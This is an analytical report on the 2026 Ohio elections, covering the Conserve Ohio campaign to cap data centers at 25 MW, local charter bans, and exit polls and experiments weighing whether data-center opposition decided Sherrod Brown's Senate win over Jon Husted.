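Many of the Ohio measures grew out of a failed attempt to change the state constitution. In March 2026, a grassroots group called Conserve Ohio filed an amendment that would ban new data centers with a total power demand above 25 MW. *Everyday Americans are fighting to take down data centers* (Tandanpolie, 2026) describes the campaign as the work of rural Ohioans.

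Ohio Attorney General Dave Yost approved Conserve Ohio's petition for circulation on March 26. The group then had until July 1 to collect 413,487 valid signatures, or more than 4,000 a day. It fell short, according to The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026). On June 22, the group announced it would aim for the 2027 ballot instead, Ballotpedia News reports.

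Montminy says the 25 MW threshold is aimed at hyperscale sites. That much power could supply about 20,000 homes, by the conversion Senator Blumenthal used for Meta's Hyperion project, so the amendment would still allow a fairly large data center. The amendment counts total demand, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting a project into smaller buildings. The 25 MW figure is partly arbitrary. The moratorium that Maine's governor vetoed in April would have started at 20 MW.

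Some reports, including News and Sentinel's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers will not be on* (2026), give the limit as 25 megawatts "per month". A megawatt measures the rate of electricity use, not the total, so the phrase presumably refers to a site's highest demand in a month.

The 25 MW threshold then spread through local measures. Nine Ohio communities passed versions of the proposed amendment, according to the VW Independent. Ruddock reports that all ten city and village charter amendments supported by Conserve Ohio passed. Both counts could be right if one of the ten did not follow the state proposal. Voters in Mandan, North Dakota, are due to decide on December 15 whether to ban data centers of 25 MW or more.

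An Ohio council cannot amend a city's charter, its basic law, without another public vote, so these charter bans are harder to undo than moratoriums, which local officials adopt and can later lift. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before the election (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

The bans may be less effective against projects already under way. In Trenton, north of Cincinnati, 80% of voters approved a 25 MW limit. *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reports that the vote blocks a plan for the city to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data center. But Prologis, a real estate company, was already building another data center there, and *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* (Knobel, 2026) reports that the effect on that project was unclear. A developer with permits could argue in court that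 a later ban does not apply to it. Business groups have already sued over the referendum in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that gave voters a say over large tax incentives.

Conserve Ohio is also urging state legislators to pass a 12-month moratorium before the end of 2026. Record turnout in November will make the group's constitutional amendment harder to qualify in 2027, according to *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026). Ohio requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, so every additional 100,000 votes in that race requires another 10,000 signatures.

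## Whether the issue decided votes for candidates

Sherrod Brown won the Ohio Senate seat by 5.3 percentage points, with 2,354,302 votes (50.2%) to Jon Husted's 2,104,029 (44.9%). Most of the remaining votes went to a Libertarian and a left-wing independent. Ohio certified its results on December 4. A record 4.7 million people voted, 59.2% of those registered, according to The VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026).

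The race looked closer on election night. *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that CNN projected Brown's win when he led by 1.9 points with an estimated 88% of the vote counted. If that estimate was right, Brown took about 63% of the remaining votes and Husted about 32%. Audits could still change the totals slightly. Officials in Lucas County added more than 2,500 missing votes during a recount, which changed the winner of a state House race, but Brown's lead is about 100 times that number.

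Husted's defeat alone doesn't show that data centers were the anchor around his neck, as the NRSC had called them in August, because Republicans lost in most of the country. They lost nine Senate seats, at least 45 House seats and the governorships of Alaska, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada, Ohio and Texas. The day after the election, ABC News' *How Democrats flipped the Senate blue* (2026) projected a Democratic Senate majority, which the party would have won even without Ohio.

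Ohio also moved toward the Democrats by about as much as the country did. Trump carried the state by 11.2 points in 2024, so Brown's win was a shift of 16.5 points. In the national vote for the House, Democrats went from losing by 2.6 points in 2024 to winning by 14.2, a shift of 16.8. If the attacks over data centers hurt Husted unusually badly, something else must have offset the damage. That could have been advertising, since Republicans spent more than $200 million on it to defend him, according to Lotz (2026), in *Democrats flip Ohio Senate seat with Sherrod Brown comeback win*.

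### Husted and the other Republicans on the ballot

Ohioans voted for several statewide offices on the same day, and Democrats won all except auditor. The other races give some idea of how a Republican without Husted's record on data centers would have done.

| Race | Democrat | Republican | Democratic lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate | Brown, 2,354,302 | Husted, 2,104,029 | 5.3 points |
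| Treasurer | Walsh, 2,336,832 | Edwards, 2,261,509 | 1.6 points |
| Attorney general | Kulewicz, 2,339,658 | Faber, 2,285,707 | 1.2 points |

*Votes in three statewide races in Ohio, November 3, 2026*

Husted received about 182,000 fewer votes than Keith Faber, the Republican candidate for attorney general. Something about Husted or his race evidently put off people who were willing to vote Republican, and data centers may have been part of the reason.

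Brown gained little from this. He received only about 15,000 more votes than the Democrat who ran against Faber for attorney general. That race had only two candidates, while the two minor Senate candidates and write-ins took about 228,000 votes. Many of the missing Republicans probably voted Libertarian, and some of them might have done so in any race with a Libertarian candidate. But Greg Levy, an independent who ran on a socialist platform, probably took votes from Brown, so more Republicans may have crossed over to Brown than the 15,000-vote difference suggests.

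Even if Husted had matched Faber's vote total, Brown would have beaten him by about 69,000 votes. This is the best evidence that Husted's record alone didn't lose Republicans the seat. It isn't conclusive, because anger about data centers may have taken votes from every Republican on the ballot, including Faber.

Amy Acton beat Vivek Ramaswamy for governor by 5 points in the election-night count (Dennison, 2026, *Final Unofficial Results in State and Federal Elections*). She won by nearly the same margin as Brown, although data centers drew less attention in the governor's race. The comparison is imperfect because Ramaswamy had also praised the data center boom before he turned against it.

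### What voters told the exit polls

Exit polls in 2026 covered whether voters wanted a data center nearby and, separately, whether the issue had affected their votes.

Lundry reports that NBC News found 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, and that the Associated Press's AP Voter Poll found about three-quarters did. CBS News also found 76% opposed, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. NBC and CBS have shared exit poll data in past elections, so their identical totals may come from the same poll. These reports don't include a percentage for Ohio, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found big majorities opposed in every Senate battleground.

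CBS News concluded that this opposition helped Democrats, because most voters who opposed data centers backed Democratic candidates. But opponents made up three-quarters of the electorate, and Democrats won 56% of the national House vote, so most opponents would probably have voted Democratic even if the issue had not affected anyone's vote.

CBS News also found that most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted Republican. In Ohio, 90% of Republicans voted for Husted. If 62% of Ohio Republicans opposed a local data center, the same share as Republicans nationally, then at least 52% would have both opposed one and voted for him.

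The second question, about influence on votes, produced answers from 1% to 57%.

| Survey | Measure | Share of voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers a crucial factor | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers a crucial factor | About 25% |
| TrueDot, asked directly | Candidates' positions influenced vote a lot or some | 57% |
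| TrueDot, yes-or-no question first | Candidates' positions influenced vote | 33% |
| TrueDot | Data centers the most important issue in vote | 3% |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centers the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI the issue that drove vote | 1% |

*How much data centers or AI mattered to voters in 2026, by survey and measure*

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial, close to the AP exit poll's figure of about one in four. NBC's headline figure of 56% is higher because it also includes the 33% who called them major.

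The voters NBC surveyed could also call several issues important. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90%, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74%, immigration enforcement for 73%, and AI and data centers for 56%. On average, voters rated nearly four of the five issues that highly. A high rating doesn't mean that the issue changed a vote, because a loyal Democrat could sincerely call data centers a major factor and still have voted the same way if Ohio had none.

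### The TrueDot experiment

On October 29, the polling company TrueDot tested how much the form of the question affects the answer. OpenAI paid for the survey of 1,952 registered voters nationwide. TrueDot divided them at random into two halves:

1. It asked the first half directly how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. Of these voters, 57% answered "a lot" or "some".
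2. It asked the second half whether candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote at all. Only people who answered yes then had to say how much. Counting everyone in this half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote.

With about 976 voters in each half, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points. The gap was 24 points, so the form of the question must have caused most of it. The direct question implies that the issue had some influence, and people who have never thought about data centers may choose "some" because it sounds reasonable. Lundry thinks many people will say an issue mattered somewhat unless they first have a chance to say it didn't.

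The true figure may not be 33%, because some people may answer no to finish the survey faster and others may not recognize what influenced them. Still, NBC's 56% came from asking voters to rate the importance of AI and data centers, and an initial yes-or-no question would probably have lowered that figure too.

OpenAI rents data centers and would benefit if politicians believed that the issue changes few votes. Random assignment makes it hard for a sponsor to create such a gap, but a sponsor can choose the questions. But other surveys support the low ranking. In TrueDot's survey, data centers ranked 14th of 15 issues, with 3% naming them the most important. NBC's October poll also found 3%, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option" in its post-election survey (Mills, 2026, *AI barely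 drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

### Could 3% of voters decide a race?

An issue that matters most to 3% of voters can change the result of a close election. Each voter who switched from Husted to Brown would change the margin by two votes, so about 125,000 switches, or 2.7% of everyone who voted, would account for Brown's entire lead.

If 3% of Ohio voters considered data centers the most important issue, that would be about 141,000 people. For the issue to have decided the Senate race, nearly nine in ten of those voters would have to have switched from Husted to Brown. That is unlikely, because Democrats were already more opposed to data centers. If a quarter of those 141,000 voters had switched, Brown's lead would have grown by 1.5 points.

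The share may have been higher in Ohio than nationally. Navigator Research found in August that Ohioans ranked data centers and rising utility rates higher among their concerns than voters in other battleground states did. People who ranked another issue first could also have switched partly because of data centers. An effect of a point or two on the margin is therefore easy to believe, but a 5-point effect would require many more Husted supporters to switch over this one issue.

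### Prices, corruption and Trump

Lundry argues that 2026 was an election about affordability and that data centers were the part of that issue voters could see. People can vote against a large building near their homes, especially if they expect it to raise their electricity bills, in a way they can't vote against grocery prices.

Surveys suggest that many voters connected data centers with higher electricity prices. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centers, at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each and water use at 13%. In a University of Houston survey, 76% of Texas voters said they would expect to pay more for electricity if a data center opened nearby. Electric bills were already a burden for many households. Consumer Reports found that about 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their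 electric bill had gone up, and that one in five Americans had cut back on groceries to pay it.

Reason uses the same connection to argue that surveys understate the issue's importance. A voter angry about data centers because of an electric bill may tell a pollster that their top issue is the cost of living. Brown's campaign gave voters a reason to blame Husted for part of that cost, which would have been harder to do with the price of beef.

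But the connection to prices also makes it harder to attribute the result to data centers. Inflation had been the top issue in YouGov's surveys since 2022, long before most people had an opinion about data centers. On the eve of the election, it led jobs and the economy by 19 points and immigration by 23. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 38% chose the economy, 27% grocery costs and 10% data centers. Voters who were unhappy about prices had plenty of reasons to vote against the party in power, even without advertisements about data centers.

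The issue of data centers also overlapped with that of corruption. WYSU reported that in one advertisement, Brown called Husted the face of data centers and asked, "who's he really working for?" In TrueDot's survey, 28% said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centers themselves. Some voters may have cared little about data centers but taken Husted's record on them as a sign that he favored large companies over voters.

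Trump's unpopularity is the strongest competing explanation. In Ohio's exit poll, 57% of voters disapproved of his performance as president, and Brown won 85% of them. Husted won 93% of the 41% who approved. Almost all of Brown's votes therefore came from people who disapproved of Trump.

Trump had become less popular in Ohio before Brown's first television ad about data centers. The share of Ohio voters with a favorable view of him fell from 52% in November 2024 to 42% at the start of June 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), and the ad came a month later. In an April poll by Bowling Green State University, 15% of Ohioans said they had some regret about voting for Trump, and respondents' top concerns were the economy, the war in Iran and the state of democracy. David Niven, the University of Cincinnati political scientist, told Stevenson before the election that "the biggest factor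 right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted".

About 10% of Ohioans who voted for Trump in 2024 chose Brown. That is some 230,000 people, a large enough group to decide the race. Their disapproval of Trump could have come from prices, the war or his defense of data centers, so his approval rating doesn't explain why they switched. To find out, pollsters would need to publish this group's answers on data centers and the other issues, and compare them with those of Trump voters who stayed with Husted.

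### Whether the advertisements worked

Brown led Husted by 8 points in both the June and August Fox News polls, before and after his advertisements about data centers began in early July. Six other pollsters surveyed the race before and after they began.

| Pollster | Before the ads | First poll after | Last poll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | Brown by 8 (June) | Brown by 8 (August) | Brown by 7 (October) |
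| New York Times and Siena | Husted by 3 (June) | Brown by 3 (September) | Brown by 5 (October) |
| Bowling Green State University | Husted by 3 (April) | Brown by 3 (September) | Brown by 6 (October) |
| Tulchin Research, a Democratic firm | Brown by 4 (June) | Brown by 4 (August) | |
| Echelon Insights, a Republican firm | Husted by 6 (April) | Tied (October) | |
| Quantus Insights, a Republican firm | Husted by 2 (March) | Tied (September) | |
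| Emerson College | Husted by 3 (December 2025) | Husted by 2 (October 31–November 1) | |

*Leads in Ohio Senate polls before and after Brown's data center advertisements began*

Three of the seven pollsters found a shift of at least 6 points toward Brown, and the other four found little or no change. A poll of this size can easily miss a candidate's true lead by 6 to 9 points, so chance could explain much of the disagreement. Bowling Green and Emerson also switched from surveying registered voters before the advertisements to surveying likely voters afterward.

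National conditions could have shifted opinion toward Brown in the same months. The governor's race allows a rough check, because Ramaswamy and Acton faced the same conditions but talked less about data centers. In April, WYSU reported that a Bowling Green poll had Ramaswamy ahead by 1 point. Between that poll and the election, the governor's race moved about 6 points toward the Democrat and the Senate race about 8. Between Fox News' June poll and the election, however, the governor's race moved 4 points toward the Democrat while Brown's lead shrank by nearly 3. The polls therefore don't consistently show that the advertisements moved the Senate race.

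Campaign professionals were also unsure. Just before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly with voters, according to Reason, and some candidates had started talking about other things. Yet spending on ads about data centers had reached $173 million by October 31, so many campaigns evidently thought the subject was worth the money for most of the fall.

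After the election, Reason reported that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. If the comparison were fair, it would count against the NRSC's belief that Brown kept attacking because the attack worked. But Reason relies on a post on X and gives no figures or method. Lundry thinks candidates who ran against data centers "did well", which mostly means that they won. Democrats won nearly everywhere that year, so winning is weak evidence that the issue helped these candidates.

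*Reason* suggests that the advertisements lost their force because Republicans had adopted the same position. Ohio partly fits this explanation. Brown and Husted agreed on most of the policy by August, but Brown could still distinguish himself by attacking Husted's earlier promotion of data centers. A Democrat whose opponent had never promoted them would have had less to attack.

A simpler explanation is that campaigns buy more advertising in competitive places. Suppose Democrats gain 15 points everywhere and advertisements about data centers add another 2. A Democrat who runs them in a district Trump won by 8 points will win by 9, while one who runs none in a district Trump lost by 10 will win by 25. The first candidate would seem to have done 16 points worse, even though the advertisements helped.

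A better comparison would measure how far each state or district shifted from its 2024 vote. By that measure, Brown did about as well as Democrats nationally, which is evidence that his advertisements about data centers neither helped him much nor seriously hurt him. But he is only one candidate, and his race was unusually expensive. By August, he had spent $2.4 million on broadcast advertisements about data centers, though he may have spent more on them afterward. That is less than half of 1% of all advertising in the race, which later passed $500 million, according to Columbus Dispatch reporting that Stevenson cites.

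### What precincts and panels could show

As of early December, no study appears to have used Ohio's precinct or county results to test whether the issue changed votes there. The state is well suited to such a study because Brown was the Democratic Senate candidate in both 2024 and 2026. Researchers could compare the change in his vote in precincts near a proposed data center with the change in similar precincts elsewhere. They could then subtract the change for other Democrats to remove the effect of a precinct's general shift against Republicans.

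If Brown gained more near the proposed sites, that would suggest local disputes had changed votes. If he didn't, data centers could still have helped him statewide, because his advertisements and the higher capacity price affected people across Ohio. Researchers could look for that wider effect by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets, one of which aired his advertisements more often.

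The county results are only weak evidence of whether data centers decided votes. Brown became the first Democrat since 1986 to win Delaware County in a Senate election. The county is just north of Columbus, near the state's largest cluster of data centers, but it is also a wealthy suburban area with many college graduates, a group Brown won by 59% to 37% across Ohio. He also won back Lake, Mahoning and Trumbull counties in the northeast, far from that cluster.

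The results in towns that voted directly on data centers are also weak evidence of whether the issue decided votes for candidates. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a Newsweek event that Democrats and Republicans voted similarly on the measures in places that restricted data centers, Mills reports. Exit polls found that Husted won 60% of Ohio's rural vote, so many people in rural Ohio must have voted against a data center and for Husted on the same ballot.

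A panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once, would come closest to showing whether the issue decided votes. Pollsters would have needed to ask Ohioans about data centers and the Senate race in June and again in November. If Husted supporters who disliked data centers in June later switched to Brown more often than otherwise similar Husted supporters, the issue probably had an effect. Interviewing people only after the election is much less useful, because voters may adopt their candidate's explanation for a choice they had already made.

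### What followed the vote

The stock market fell sharply after the election. CBS News ran its exit poll report with a video whose title linked the fall to Americans' rebuke of data center development. This is plausible, since companies that make AI chips or rent out computing power are worth less if communities refuse data centers. But Democrats had also won control of both houses of Congress, which gave investors other reasons to sell. If data centers were the main cause, shares in chipmakers and data center builders should have fallen much further than shares in banks or supermarkets.

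The industry group Infrastructure for America announced its good actor pledge the day after the vote. In an August memo quoted by Signal Ohio, the NRSC had advised the industry to repair its "toxic brand" quickly. Buchanan's focus groups suggest that will be difficult. Participants described data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When they heard that the buildings support services such as GPS and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well and asked why the country needed more data centers.

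In the memo, the committee also predicted that if the issue was still as potent in November, "elected officials everywhere will treat Ohio as their reason to work ...", according to Downs. Several developments fit this prediction. The city council in Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium six days after the election, and Conserve Ohio pressed legislators for a 12-month statewide pause. Democrats who had taken hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all centers of construction, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

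None of these actions shows that Husted's defeat changed anyone's mind. Edmond already had its moratorium, Conserve Ohio had campaigned since March, and the three incoming governors had taken their positions before the election. Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had also become more skeptical of data centers by then. Abbott, a Republican, lost and Shapiro, a Democrat, won, so becoming more skeptical did not guarantee a win or prevent one.

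Politicians may act on the belief that data centers decided the Ohio race even if they did not. Within minutes of the result, Lotz recalled that Brown had attacked Husted as the face of data centers and that the NRSC had warned the attacks were working. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026) wrote that night in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* that affordability and data center expansion had "played heavily" in the campaign. An official reading such coverage would have little reason to risk defending a controversial project.

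When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, though only 1% said AI had driven their vote. Regulating data centers could therefore be popular even if ignoring them would lose a politician few votes.

Some Democrats want to keep building data centers. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, warned against treating the opposition as a national mandate, because parts of the country want economic development. "I don't think banning America from building these things is a good idea," he said at the Newsweek event. The new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia don't take office until January 2027, and Brown's seat is up for election again in 2028.
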